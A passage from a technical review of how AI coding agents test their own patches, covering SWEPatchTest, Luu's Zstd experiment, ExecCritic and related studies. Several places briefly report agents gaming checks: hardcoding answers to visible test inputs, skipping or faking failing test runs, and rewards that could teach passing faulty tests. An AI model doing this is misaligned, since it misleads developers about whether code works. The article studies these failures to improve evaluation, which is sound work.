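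The researchers started with 1,144 tasks from three collections, SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. A language model scored the quality of the official tests, and people reviewed the results, because weak tests would give the patches wrong labels. The researchers then removed tasks where a panel of agents consistently wrote fail-to-pass tests. The remaining 619 tasks cover ten programming languages and are harder on average than the original set.

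The patches came from agents built on many models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-6 Astra. A patch counts as correct if it passes the official tests. After removing near-duplicates, Lu and colleagues had 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 wrong ones, or about 45 and 89 per task.

For each task, they run the agent's tests unchanged on the buggy code, the reference fix and every patch in the two pools. They then calculate three numbers:

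- *g* is 1 if the tests fail on the buggy code and pass on the reference fix, and 0 otherwise.
- *w* is the share of wrong patches that the tests reject.
- *c* is the share of correct patches that the tests accept.

A patch is accepted only if every test passes. A timeout or a missing library counts as neither acceptance nor rejection, so tests that don't run properly lower both shares.

Averaging each number over the 619 tasks gives the reproduction rate, the rejection rate and the acceptance rate. The researchers combine the last two in their harmonic mean, which they call F1:

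F1 = 2 × rejection rate × acceptance rate / (rejection rate + acceptance rate)

Their strictest measure, the joint validation rate, is the share of tasks where *g*, *w* and *c* all equal 1, meaning the tests reproduce the bug, reject every wrong patch and accept every correct one.

### Why both rates are needed

Suppose six agents have proposed patches for `last_page`. Two are correct: `max(1, math.ceil(total / size))` and `max(1, -(-total // size))`. The other four are wrong:

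- `math.ceil(total / size)` gives an empty list no pages.
- `total // size` loses the partly filled page and also gives an empty list no pages.
- `max(1, total // size)` repairs the empty list but still loses the partly filled page.
- `total // size + 1  # or math.ceil?` is the original bug with a comment.

The table shows how different tests would score on them. In the last two rows, the arrows give the page count the test expects for each number of articles.

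| Test | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assert False` | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| `assert last_page(20, 10) > 0` | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| `assert last_page(20, 10) == 2` | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.40 |
| `assert "math.ceil" in source` | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 20 → 2, 25 → 3, 0 → 0 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| 20 → 2, 25 → 3, 0 → 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

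The first test rejects every patch, so it catches all the wrong ones. It is still useless, because it would also make an agent revise a correct fix. The ordinary average of its two rates would be 50 percent, but their harmonic mean is zero, as it is whenever either rate is zero.

In the fifth test, which looks thorough, the author copied the expected answer for an empty list from the tempting fix. *R2E-Gym* (2025) calls this kind of assertion a toxic test, one that some wrong patch passes and every correct patch fails. It also found that typically fewer than 20 percent of generated tests could distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones.

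The search for `math.ceil` scores higher here than the test on 20 articles only because of which six patches were used. Adding one more wrong patch, `math.ceil(total / size) + 1`, raises the test's F1 to 0.57 and lowers the search's to 0.44. Scores like these mean little without a large and varied collection of patches, and they are comparable only between agents tested on the same collection.

F1 can also overstate how well an agent tests its fixes, because Lu and colleagues average the rates over tasks before combining them. If an agent's tests rejected everything on half the tasks and accepted everything on the other half, its rates and F1 would all be 50 percent, even though none of its tests would be useful and its joint validation rate would be zero.

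### How twelve agents did

Lu and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and agent program. Most models ran in their maker's own program, such as Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code for the Claude models. The table gives percentages for the eight that the researchers report in full.

| Model | Reproduces the bug | Rejects wrong patches | Accepts correct patches | F1 | Joint validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
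| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3 | 88.6 | 50.2 | 64.1 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1 | 83.7 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2 | 85.9 | 66.8 | 75.1 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1 | 80.2 | 40.6 | 54.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 49.6 | 84.7 | 61.7 | 71.4 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.0 | 82.5 | 49.4 | 61.8 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.9 | 80.5 | 44.6 | 57.4 | 3.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.8 | 85.4 | 53.6 | 65.8 | 3.7 |

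All eight were better at rejecting wrong patches than at accepting correct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught the most wrong patches but accepted only half the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the other four combinations, was more balanced. Its tests rejected 74.1 percent of wrong patches and accepted 76.5 percent of correct ones, but its joint validation rate was only 5.5 percent.

Joint validation is very demanding because a single wrong verdict fails the task, and each task has about 133 patches on average. If a set of tests were right about each patch 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would judge all 133 correctly only about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved joint validation on 57 tasks, but its lead over Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 could be chance. I would put more weight on the acceptance rates, which are low even without an all-or-nothing rule.

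GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied a lot between collections. On SWE-bench Multilingual, its tests rejected 82.6 percent of wrong patches and accepted 79.2 percent of correct ones. On DeepSWE, which consists of long engineering tasks, they rejected 96.8 percent of wrong patches and accepted 34.3 percent of correct ones. When task descriptions are longer, tests may be more likely to require behavior that the task didn't specify, but the collections also differ in other ways.

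Some of the disagreements aren't the agent's fault. For example, the web server Caddy failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests that reproduced the bug and passed on the reference fix. But they accepted a patch labelled wrong because they ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. They also rejected a patch labelled correct because they required an error when the setting was empty. The bug report doesn't cover either point. The agent made the second mistake by inventing a requirement, but the official tests may be too strict about the order.

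### How far the two studies fit together

SWEPatchTest offers a possible explanation for the small effect of changing the prompts, because tests that are poor at telling correct patches from wrong ones would add little to repair. Suppose 70 of 100 patches are correct, close to GPT-5.2's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, and the tests are as good as GPT-5.6 Sol's. They would accept about 35 of the 70 correct patches and at most three or four of the 30 wrong ones. About nine in ten of the accepted patches would be correct, so a pass would be good evidence. But more than half of the patches that didn't pass would also be correct. An agent that took every failure as a fault in its patch would often change code that worked.

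To improve a fix, a test also has to lead the agent to edit the program. When Lin and colleagues placed no limits on what agents could run, Claude Code edited the program after running a test in 67.5 percent of tasks, and Codex did so in 31.0 percent. In the remaining tasks, testing could at most confirm a patch the agent was going to submit anyway.

In SWEPatchTest, each of the eight agents' tests in the table rejected more than 80 percent of wrong patches. Yet in Lin and colleagues' study, at least one of the agent's own checks had passed on most of the tasks that Claude Code or Codex failed both with and without execution. These results can both be true because they measure different things. Lin and colleagues counted any pass during the run, even from a test that had little to do with the bug. An agent also keeps revising its patch until its tests pass, so the wrong patches it submits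 are mostly ones that its tests can't catch. SWEPatchTest uses patches from many agents, and most of those patches never had to pass the tests being evaluated.

An agent's tests can also be based on the same misunderstanding as its patch. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks with short reference fixes that none of their 19 agents solved. In ten of them, the best agents repaired the wrong part of the program or misjudged how far the fix should reach, and the patches passed the agents' own tests. For example, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution setting on high-density screens and then saved the doubled value, so the number grew each time someone saved and reopened the figure. The developers' three-line fix restored the original value before saving. The best agent instead edited four files of display code to stop the doubling. Tests based on the same diagnosis would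 check the display and could easily miss the saved file. SWEPatchTest can't detect this link between an agent's patch and its tests, so its rejection rates may be too optimistic for an agent checking its own work.

The explanation therefore remains plausible but unproven. The prompt experiment used older models on mostly easier tasks, and its agents printed far more values than they asserted. A file that only prints values would get no credit in SWEPatchTest for catching a wrong patch, although its output might have led the agent to the right fix. SWEPatchTest's agents also set out to write tests, whereas those in the prompt experiment wrote them while working on a patch.

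Lu and colleagues also trained a model to write better tests, which is closer to a direct check. They first trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, on 1.9 billion tokens of agents repairing bugs. They then made three versions with additional examples of agents writing tests. The first used examples whose tests reproduced the bug. The second used the same amount from the same source, selected by how well the tests accepted correct patches and rejected wrong ones. The third used twice as many examples as the second, selected in the same way.

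| Training | F1 | Joint validation | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair only | 22.8 | 1.3 | 67.5 | 55.1 | 46.6 |
| Plus tests that reproduce the bug | 50.4 | 2.3 | 69.5 | 62.1 | 49.0 |
| Plus tests that judge patches well | 56.5 | 3.2 | 70.2 | 63.0 | 49.2 |
| Plus twice as many of the latter | 60.2 | 3.9 | 71.8 | 63.3 | 50.7 |

The last three columns give the average percentage of bugs the model fixed on three versions of SWE-bench. The model that learned to write better tests also became better at repair. The final version needed fewer steps, averaging 80.7 on SWE-bench Verified instead of 106.7. Joint validation tripled, but only from 8 tasks to 24.

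Most of the improvement in repair came from adding any test-writing examples. Choosing them by how well the tests evaluated patches added less than one percentage point on each benchmark. The versions with test-writing examples also had at least twice as much training data as the version without them, and Lu and colleagues did not train a version with the same amount of extra repair examples. Some of the gain may therefore come from more training on real projects rather than from better tests.

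## Asking an agent to test better: the Zstd experiment

Most people who use a coding agent can't retrain its model, but they can tell it how to test. In September 2026, Luu published an experiment on whether that helps. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had to implement Zstd, a widely used format for compressing data, in Rust. Some received only the task, while others were also told to use a particular testing technique or tool.

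### How the experiment worked

The task came from an earlier comparison of programming languages. There, Luu gave agents the format's public specification and a list of corrections, and asked them to write a complete decoder, which turns compressed data back into the original. The agents had no internet access and never saw the tests used to grade their work. Luu considers hidden tests necessary because agents that can see the tests sometimes write code that recognises a test's input and returns the stored answer.

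The new experiment had 30 conditions. Twenty-six were different prompts. One added nothing to the task, one added "Make no mistakes", and most of the others named a technique or tool. In the other four conditions, the agent had a skill, a file of instructions that it can open when the file seems relevant. Luu ran each condition 80 times at medium reasoning effort and 80 times at a higher setting, for about 4,800 runs in all. A condition's score was the share of its runs that passed every hidden test.

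No technique did much better than the rest. Adding no instruction came ninth of the 30. "Make no mistakes", which Luu had included as a joke, scored slightly higher, but Luu couldn't tell those agents' behaviour apart from that of agents with no added instruction.

### What agents did when told to use a technique

| Technique | How it works | What agents mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development (TDD) | Write a failing test, write just enough code to pass it, repeat | Wrote twice as many tests, but rarely in small steps |
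| Property-based testing | State a rule that every correct result obeys, and have a library try many generated inputs | Checked a few simple rules |
| Fuzzing | Feed the program large numbers of randomised inputs | Sent random bytes, which the decoder rejected |
| Differential testing | Give the same inputs to separate implementations and compare the results | Wrote the same thing twice |
| Formal proof | Prove mathematically that a program, or a model of it, meets a specification | Proved simple facts about parts that rarely had bugs |

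In nearly every condition, agents relied on the ordinary tests they would have written anyway and added a little of the technique named in the prompt. Writing more ordinary tests didn't help either. When Luu told agents to use Rust's built-in test framework, they wrote twice as many tests at medium effort, but correctness didn't improve.

The proofs were often empty. One assumed that three numbers were above zero and no larger than a limit, then concluded the same thing. With TLA+, a language for modelling how a system behaves, 159 of 160 agents wrote a model, but Luu found no case where a problem in the model led to a change in the Rust code. Kani, a tool that checks the Rust code itself, caught one non-trivial bug in 160 runs.

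Fuzzing mostly failed because random bytes rarely get past the few lines of the decoder that reject bad files. A normal Zstd file begins with a fixed four-byte marker, which four random bytes match about once in 4.3 billion tries. Agents also made random changes to valid files, with much the same result. They generated random inputs with a sensible structure in only 10 of 160 runs, but half of those runs found real bugs.

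Structure can also supply the right answer. If a fuzzer calls `last_page` with a random number of articles, it has no expected result to compare with and can check little more than that the answer is at least 1, which the original bug satisfies. A better test picks the number of pages and works backwards:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(pages=st.integers(1, 1000), size=st.integers(1, 100))
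def test_full_pages(pages, size):
    assert last_page(pages * size, size) == pages
```

Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python, generates the values. Every input fills its last page exactly, so the original function fails on all of them. The programmer Yossi Kreinin, commenting on Luu's results, suggests that generated inputs also help by forcing the test's author to write down what makes an answer correct, instead of copying the program's output.

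### Two inputs that hide a bug

Parts of a Zstd file must be read backwards, from the last bit to the first. Agents often got this order wrong, and their tests missed the mistake because the test data was a palindrome. Suppose the stored bits are 0011. A correct decoder reads 1100, and one that reads them forwards gets 0011, so a test on this input catches the mistake. With 0110, both decoders get 0110, so the test passes either way. A hand-picked row of zeros always hides the bug. Random data rarely would, because only one in 256 strings of 16 bits is a palindrome.

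Another common bug was in a formula that Zstd uses to read a large count from two bytes:

`byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`

Here `<< 8` multiplies by 256, and `0x7F00` is 32,512. Many agents wrote `|` (bitwise OR) instead of the last `+`. Bitwise OR gives a 1 in each binary position where either number has a 1. The result equals the sum only if the two numbers never have a 1 in the same position, because then there is nothing to carry.

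| byte1 | byte2 | With `+` | With `\|` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32,512 | 32,512 |
| 5 | 0 | 32,517 | 32,517 |
| 0 | 1 | 32,768 | **32,512** |
| 0 | 2 | 33,024 | **32,512** |

(Bold marks a wrong answer.)

The first byte never overlaps with the 1s in 32,512, so changing it can't expose the bug. The second byte overlaps unless it is 0 or 128. A test with any of the other 254 values would fail, but a test that leaves the second byte at 0 passes. All these tests run the faulty line, so a coverage report marks it as covered whether they pass or fail. Some agents used a solver, a program that checks logical and arithmetic statements, to prove facts about this calculation, but then wrote the wrong operator in Rust.

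Zstd can also split compressed data into four streams, with a small table of their sizes. Agents told to use TDD or the proof tool Verus were especially likely to test this with four identical streams. That test misses a decoder that mixes up the streams, because the output is still correct. The Verus agents tested the feature in 89 of 160 runs, as often as agents with no instruction, but did much worse on it, so counting the tests would not have revealed the difference.

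### Code and tests with the same mistake

A good test input won't reveal a bug if the expected answer comes from the same misunderstanding as the code. Differential testing is meant to prevent this by comparing separate implementations. Of the 160 agents told to use it, 135 made some kind of comparison, but none wrote two full decoders. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, the agents put the same bug in both versions.

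Two versions can look different and still do this. An agent might compare the original `total // size + 1` with `len(range(0, total + 1, size))`, which counts the pages that start at or before the last article. Both give the same result for every number of articles, including 20, for which they return 3.

Audits had a similar weakness. Luu told one group of 160 agents to audit their code after writing it. Of these, 152 did, and 151 reported a problem and changed something. They usually chose sensible parts of the code to examine, but often repeated their original mistake during the audit. In 42 runs, the agent gave the audit to an independent agent. Those runs scored worse, possibly because agents asked for help when the work was already going badly. Agents told to audit cost much more to run and did about as well as agents given no instruction. Luu didn't test Em Chu's stricter rules for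 audits.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much an agent's own faulty code harms its tests. Five models solved small programming problems, and the researchers kept wrong solutions that still passed at least half of the reference tests. A model then wrote tests, either in a conversation that contained the wrong solution or in a new one that contained only the task description. A bug counted as detected if a test failed on the wrong program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the code detected about 14 percent of the bugs, while tests written from the description alone detected 25 percent.

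Showing a model both the description and the code was hardly better than showing it the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to check its tests afterwards, didn't close the gap with tests written from the description alone. Those tests often triggered the faulty behaviour less than the others, yet they detected more bugs. So seeing the code seems to help a model choose inputs that trigger bugs, but it also leads the model to expect the wrong answers.

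In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) tried a partial remedy on 318 Java methods with real bugs. A model first read each buggy method and described what it was meant to do. It then wrote tests from that description without seeing the method's code.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Tests that detect the bug | Tests that assert the faulty behaviour |
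|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 2.98% | 3.84% |
| Buggy code and description | 3.17% | 3.80% |
| Description only | 4.50% | 2.69% |

Most of the benefit came from removing the code. The description can still include the bug, since the model wrote it from the faulty method. For `last_page`, a model might correctly describe the function as returning the number of the last page, or it might repeat the bug by describing the function as dividing and adding one.

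### Why writing tests first did not help

TDD scored below average in Luu's experiment, even though these results seem to favour writing tests before code. In 67 of 160 TDD runs, the agent had a failing test before it wrote much of the program, which never happened without an instruction. Luu can't explain why the tests were worse. Kreinin suggests that someone who hasn't written the code yet doesn't know which cases will be hard. That would fit the finding that models choose more revealing inputs after seeing the code.

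The studies also measured different things. Konstantinou and colleagues had a model write tests in a fresh conversation and checked whether the tests caught a bug already in the code. Luu's agents wrote both tests and code in one run, and Luu graded the finished program. If an agent misread the specification, the mistake could affect both its tests and its code, whichever it wrote first.

*TDD inside the agent loop*, a small trial by a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, also found no clear benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small business programs with and without TDD, and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the results without knowing which were which. Opus usually ranked the programs written without TDD higher, and the TDD tests were no better at catching planted faults. TDD also used about three to eight times as many tokens, although many were rereads of earlier text, which cost less.

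In one TDD run, the program added a headcount to a total in dollars, and one of its tests required that wrong sum. In another case, the tests compared the code's output with an expected answer that came from running the same code. Agents also sometimes skipped or faked the failing run, and only the agent that wrote a test was there to check why it failed.

### Luu's own instructions

Luu wrote the highest-scoring skill in about two minutes. It tells the agent to think of likely mistakes before coding and, for each one, to find an input where the mistake and the correct reading give different results. It recommends asymmetric inputs and values on both sides of a boundary, which would expose the reversed bits and the wrong operator. It also tells the agent to use structured random inputs and to work out risky results again in a fresh context, without looking at the production code.

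Agents almost never used a fresh context, so the score is little evidence of whether using one helps. The advice on random inputs worked somewhat better, and more agents generated meaningful ones. In one run, the agent recognised the bit order as a risk, derived it independently and audited the code, but still got it wrong. Its test for the bit order used a palindrome, which is the same in both directions, so the test could not detect a reversed order.

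Luu thinks the published skills did worse because they read like tutorials for someone who doesn't know the technique, but don't steer the model away from its habits, which is what it needs. One of them, for the property-based testing library Hegel, raised costs by 26 percent at medium effort and 41 percent at the higher setting without improving correctness.

Agents given another instruction file, from a collection called ECC with about 250,000 stars on GitHub, scored almost as well as agents given no instruction. But that score is misleading because it includes seven agents that never opened the file and nine that opened it late, all of which passed every test. The agents that the file actually influenced scored below average.

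### How much the ranking can show

Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking of the conditions. If every condition had a true success rate of 50 percent, a score based on 160 runs would typically be off by about four percentage points. With thirty such conditions, chance alone would put the best about 16 points above the worst. Luu's own skill may therefore have ranked first partly by luck.

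The main results also come from one model and one task. Zstd has an unusually precise specification and involves a lot of bit manipulation, where a single wrong operator can ruin the output. TDD also did badly on a second task, based on the email protocol IMAP, but Luu gives few details about it. The article is a deliberately quick write-up that leaves out most of the experimental details. Some striking early results disappeared when Luu corrected errors in the set-up, and the earlier language comparison had needed more than 100 such corrections.

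The descriptions of what agents did are stronger evidence than the ranking because they come from the runs themselves and recur across many conditions. They show that when a prompt names a technique, agents often don't use it well. Fuzzing or formal proof might still help an agent that used them properly.

### 154 tests and none for posting

An agent can also write sound tests for the wrong parts of a program. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a social app for music fans built with Claude Code. Users search for an album, write about it and submit a post. Claude wrote 154 end-to-end tests, which operate the app as a user would, in 17 files. They included 33 tests for groups of fans on tour, 25 for song battles and four for badges, but none of the 154 submitted a post through the app's interface.

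The 11 tests in `post.spec.ts` checked only that pages appeared. Other tests needed posts, for example to check that a user could like one. They created these posts with a helper function that sent the data straight to the server, bypassing the search box, the form and the submit button. A coverage report for the server would therefore count the code that saves a post as tested, even if the button were broken.

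The project's instructions included this rule in bold: "Write a new test for every new user-facing behavior." After that rule appeared, Claude added 113 tests in ten new files. Meiklejohn thinks Claude failed to prioritise, because it wrote tests for whatever it had just built. The rule's wording may have contributed, since posting was already several weeks old and an agent that followed the rule literally had no reason to go back and test it.

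The gap mattered when Meiklejohn noticed that more than 25 of the server's routes didn't require a login. The repair touched every page of the app, and no test could show whether users could still post afterwards. Meiklejohn reports that several things broke but doesn't mention posting among them, so the case shows that the gap was a serious risk, but not that it let a bug through.

Meiklejohn then asked Claude to measure coverage. The report showed that the tests ran 42 percent of the server's request-handling code and never reached 263 functions. But Claude had also put part of the measuring code into the production server, which crashed on startup because the normal build lacked a required option. Starting that build once would have revealed the problem.

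### What changes when a person steers

Luu's experiment gave each agent one set of instructions and no further help. In ordinary work, a person can look at the tests, notice they are all palindromes and ask for different ones. Luu finds that a few more sentences of instruction at that point often improve the work quickly. Luu bases this on experience from several projects, without a comparison group.

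In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports that fuzzers written by agents usually find real bugs within minutes but miss basic cases until someone explains how to vary the inputs. Two programmers who adopted a similar approach, Dennis Snell and Jon Surrell, found bugs in their own code, in major browsers and in the HTML specification. Luu also asked agents to explain when a bug was introduced, and about half the explanations were wrong. Requiring the agents to test their explanations by running code removed most of the wrong ones.

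A person can also change the project to make it harder for the agent to follow its usual habits. The programmer Jamie Brandon asked agents for snapshot tests, which compare output with a stored copy, but they wrote ordinary unit tests and called them snapshot tests. On another project, Brandon got reasonable end-to-end tests by moving the tests into a separate package and telling agents to keep them there and not to change the program's public interface.

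Luu's work on a board game shows what differential testing can find when the versions really are independent. Luu had agents implement the rules of Guards of Atlantis 2 mostly by themselves, checking the rulebook against other sources. Pedro Oliveira built another version by directing a model more closely. Comparing the two, they found about ten bugs in each. Luu expects that some bugs remain where both versions make the same mistake.

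## Giving the tests to a second agent: ExecCritic and Senior SWE-Bench

Having one agent write the tests and another write the patch gives some independence with less work than writing a whole program twice. If one agent misreads the task, the mistake doesn't automatically end up in both the tests and the patch. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that works this way, with a separately trained model for each role. For grading, the benchmark *Senior SWE-Bench* (Snorkel AI, 2026) has a second agent write tests for work that another agent has already finished.

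### The loop in ExecCritic

ExecCritic has a Test agent, a Repair agent and a harness, which is an ordinary program that runs the tests and passes on the results. Both agents receive the bug report and the buggy code, but they work in separate conversations.

1. The Test agent explores the project and submits new tests, the exact command that runs them, and a short file describing the behaviour they check.
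2. The harness runs the tests on a clean copy of the buggy code, where they must run properly and fail. If they pass or can't run, the Test agent gets an error report and can try again, with five submissions in all.
3. The harness freezes the first set of tests that qualifies. Neither agent can change it afterwards.
4. The Repair agent writes a first patch without any results from the frozen tests.
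5. The harness applies the patch to a fresh copy of the buggy code and runs the frozen tests. If they pass, it submits the patch at once.
6. If they fail, the Repair agent sees the output but not the tests themselves. It can revise the patch up to five times, or submit it anyway if the tests seem wrong. After a fifth unsuccessful revision, the harness submits the latest patch.

If no tests qualify, the harness submits the Repair agent's first patch.

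An agent that controls both the patch and the tests can turn a failure into a pass by changing the expected value. Freezing the tests prevents that, but it doesn't make them thorough. If the Test agent checks only `last_page(20, 10)`, the harness will submit the tempting fix without testing it on an empty list.

In one Django task, the code had to raise an error if an argument had the wrong type, but the Repair agent's first patch skipped the check for empty values. The Test agent's frozen test used an empty list, and it failed because the code raised no error. The Repair agent then changed the condition to skip the check only when the argument was missing.

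A test can also show that a patch is in the wrong place. In one case, a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx split the type `dict(str, str)` at its comma and garbled the printed text. The Repair agent first edited an unrelated parser. The test output was still garbled, and after two revisions the agent had found and fixed the right parser. The final patch passed the official tests, though it still contained the unrelated edit. Tao and colleagues chose this case because it went well, but it shows how a separate test can help an agent correct a wrong diagnosis, which the agent may also build into its own tests.

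### What a failing test proves

A failure on the buggy code doesn't prove that a test is right. The test that searches the source file for `math.ceil` would fail on that code, and so would the test that expects an empty list to have no pages.

The Test agent's instructions warn about this and tell it to test public behaviour, requiring an exact value only if the bug report, the documentation or an existing test specifies that value. The agent must also list other interpretations it considered and details it deliberately left unchecked. The harness can confirm that the agent filled in these fields, but not that the answers make sense.

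Running the tests on the reference fix would be a stronger check, but a new bug has no reference fix yet. Tao and colleagues therefore use the reference fix only for training and for measuring the Test agent. The table shows how often different models' tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix in SWE-bench Verified.

| Test writer | Valid fail-to-pass tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% |
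| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.4% |
| Codex-5.3 | 61.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model | 22.2% |
| The same Qwen model after imitating a stronger one | 39.6% |
| The same Qwen model after reinforcement learning as well | 62.2% |

### When tests made repair worse

The researchers then ran the same Repair agent, also built on the Qwen model, with tests from different sources. This table shows the percentage of tasks it solved, averaged over three runs.

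| Source of the tests | Original Repair agent | Trained Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Original Qwen model | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained Test agent | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Official fail-to-pass tests | 69.4 | 77.6 |

Tests from the original Qwen model lowered both Repair agents' scores by almost four percentage points. The loss must come from tests that rejected a correct first patch and led the Repair agent to break it. Tests that were too easy to pass can't explain it, because when a weak test accepts a wrong first patch, the harness submits that patch, just as it would have without a test.

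With `last_page`, a frozen test that requires zero pages for an empty list might lead the agent to remove the `max(1, ...)` from a correct patch. The Repair agent can submit a patch that fails the test, but evidently it didn't overrule bad tests often enough. Lu and colleagues found that agents' tests reject many correct patches, and this is a practical problem for any system that revises a patch until a test passes.

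Good tests helped even a strong model. When GPT-5.6 Sol did both jobs, in separate conversations, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5 to 85.7 percent. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it rose only from 61.6 to 62.3 percent, while feedback from the official tests raised it to 73.4 percent. Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated tests covered too little. The Test agent writes tests for one behaviour per bug, but the median Pro task has three official fail-to-pass tests, compared with one in Verified. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

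### Why training on patches may not teach testing

Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the kinds of attempts that received higher rewards more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the final patch passes the held-out tests.

Under that reward, a correct patch gets the same score whether the agent tested it thoroughly, wrote a test with no assertion or tested nothing. If a good test exposes a fault that the agent then fails to repair, the attempt gets no reward. If an agent writes a bad test alongside a correct patch, training reinforces the bad test too. Testing increases the reward only when its result leads to a better patch, so the reward doesn't directly encourage good testing.

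The Qwen model's results fit this account. It solved 61.2 percent of the tasks but wrote valid tests for only 22.2 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol had no such gap. These results don't establish the cause, because writing tests may be harder for a small model.

Tao and colleagues give the Test agent a reward of its own. It first learns to imitate 5,000 trajectories in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote tests. It then practises with reinforcement learning, where the harness runs its tests on the buggy code, the reference fix and up to eight other patches. The researchers already know from the official tests which of those patches are correct. They score the tests by balanced accuracy:

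balanced accuracy = (share of correct patches accepted + share of wrong patches rejected) / 2

An attempt that produces no valid submission earns −0.2. Tests earn 0 unless they fail on the buggy code and pass on the reference fix. Tests that do both earn 0.2 if their balanced accuracy is below 0.8, 0.5 if it is at least 0.8 but below 1, and 1.0 if it is perfect. Attempts that take many more turns than the shortest one at the same reward level earn half as much.

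The table applies this to the six `last_page` patches from the discussion of SWEPatchTest. Two are correct and four are wrong. The reference fix is `max(1, math.ceil(total / size))`.

| Test | Fails on buggy code | Passes on reference fix | Balanced accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `last_page(20, 10) > 0` | no | yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20 → 2, 25 → 3, 0 → 0 | yes | no | 0.38 | 0 |
| `"math.ceil" in source` | yes | yes | 0.50 | 0.2 |
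| 20 → 2 | yes | yes | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| 20 → 2, 25 → 3 | yes | yes | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 20 → 2, 25 → 3, 0 → 1 | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Here the agent has a direct reason to add the empty list, because that raises its reward from 0.5 to 1.0. The reward rises only because one of the wrong patches is the tempting fix. Without that patch, the test on 20 and 25 articles would already earn 1.0, so the reward can only teach the agent to catch mistakes that appear in the collection of patches.

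### Rewarding the Repair agent

During its own training, the Repair agent gets feedback from one official fail-to-pass test per task, but it can't see the test's source. Its reward depends on that test and on the full official suite.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No usable patch, or the agent edited the tests | 0 |
| The selected test fails | 0.1 |
| The selected test passes, but the full suite doesn't | 0.2 |
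| Everything passes after a revision | 1.0 |
| Everything passes on the first patch | 1.5 |

The bonus for a correct first patch discourages the agent from submitting a half-finished patch and waiting for feedback. With the bonus, the trained agent solved 68.3 percent of tasks with its first patch, compared with 66.4 percent without it. After revision, it solved 72.6 percent with the bonus and 71.4 percent without.

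In another version of the training, the researchers replaced the official test with a generated one, and the agent finished at 70.9 percent instead of 72.6. This may be because a correct patch that a faulty test rejects earns a reward of 0.1, while a wrong patch that passes the faulty test earns 0.2, so the agent learns to pass the test even when the fix is wrong. A developer who trains an agent on generated tests would first have to make sure the tests are good.

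The Test agent's results also depended on how its training began. Reinforcement learning made little progress when it started from the original Qwen model, probably because so few attempts earned any reward. Training the model first to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest test writer in the comparison, brought it to 35.4 percent valid tests, and reinforcement learning then added less than one point. When the model imitated DeepSeek first, reinforcement learning raised it from 39.6 to 62.2 percent. The DeepSeek examples included written reasoning and the GPT-5.6 Sol examples didn't, so either the teacher or the missing reasoning could explain the difference.

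The Test agent was trained only on Python projects. It did as well on Rust, with 66.7 percent valid tests, but reached only 26.1 percent on C and 2.4 percent on Java.

### Where the 11.4 points come from

The two trained agents together solved 72.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified, 11.4 percentage points more than the original Repair agent did without tests. Better first patches added 7.1 of those points, and revision with the Test agent's feedback added the other 4.3.

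Part of the gain would probably have come from any further training on repair. A Repair agent trained in the standard way, without test feedback, solved 68.7 percent with its first patch and 70.3 percent when it could revise with the trained Test agent's tests. The complete system also does more work per bug. The Test agent can take up to 60 turns, and revisions averaged 13 extra turns in the runs that needed them. Tao and colleagues didn't compare the system with a single agent given the same computation.

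The experiments also didn't compare this setup with one agent that writes both the patch and the frozen tests, so they show that the quality of the tests matters, but not how much the separation contributes. Separation isn't enough by itself, since the original Qwen model also wrote its tests in a separate conversation and made repair worse. Independent audits didn't help in Luu's Zstd experiment, either. Two agents can misread a bug report in the same way, especially when both come from the same model.

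### Grading work that has no single right form

ExecCritic works on reported bugs, where the project already has an interface to test. A new feature often needs an interface that doesn't exist yet, so its tests are harder to write in advance. In a talk for Snorkel AI, Henry Ehrenberg, who leads Senior SWE-Bench, gives an example from Harbor, a program for running evaluations. A developer added support for tasks with several steps, which Harbor recognises by a directory named `steps`. A solution that looked for `phases` instead would have worked equally well, but a test that creates a `steps` directory would fail it.

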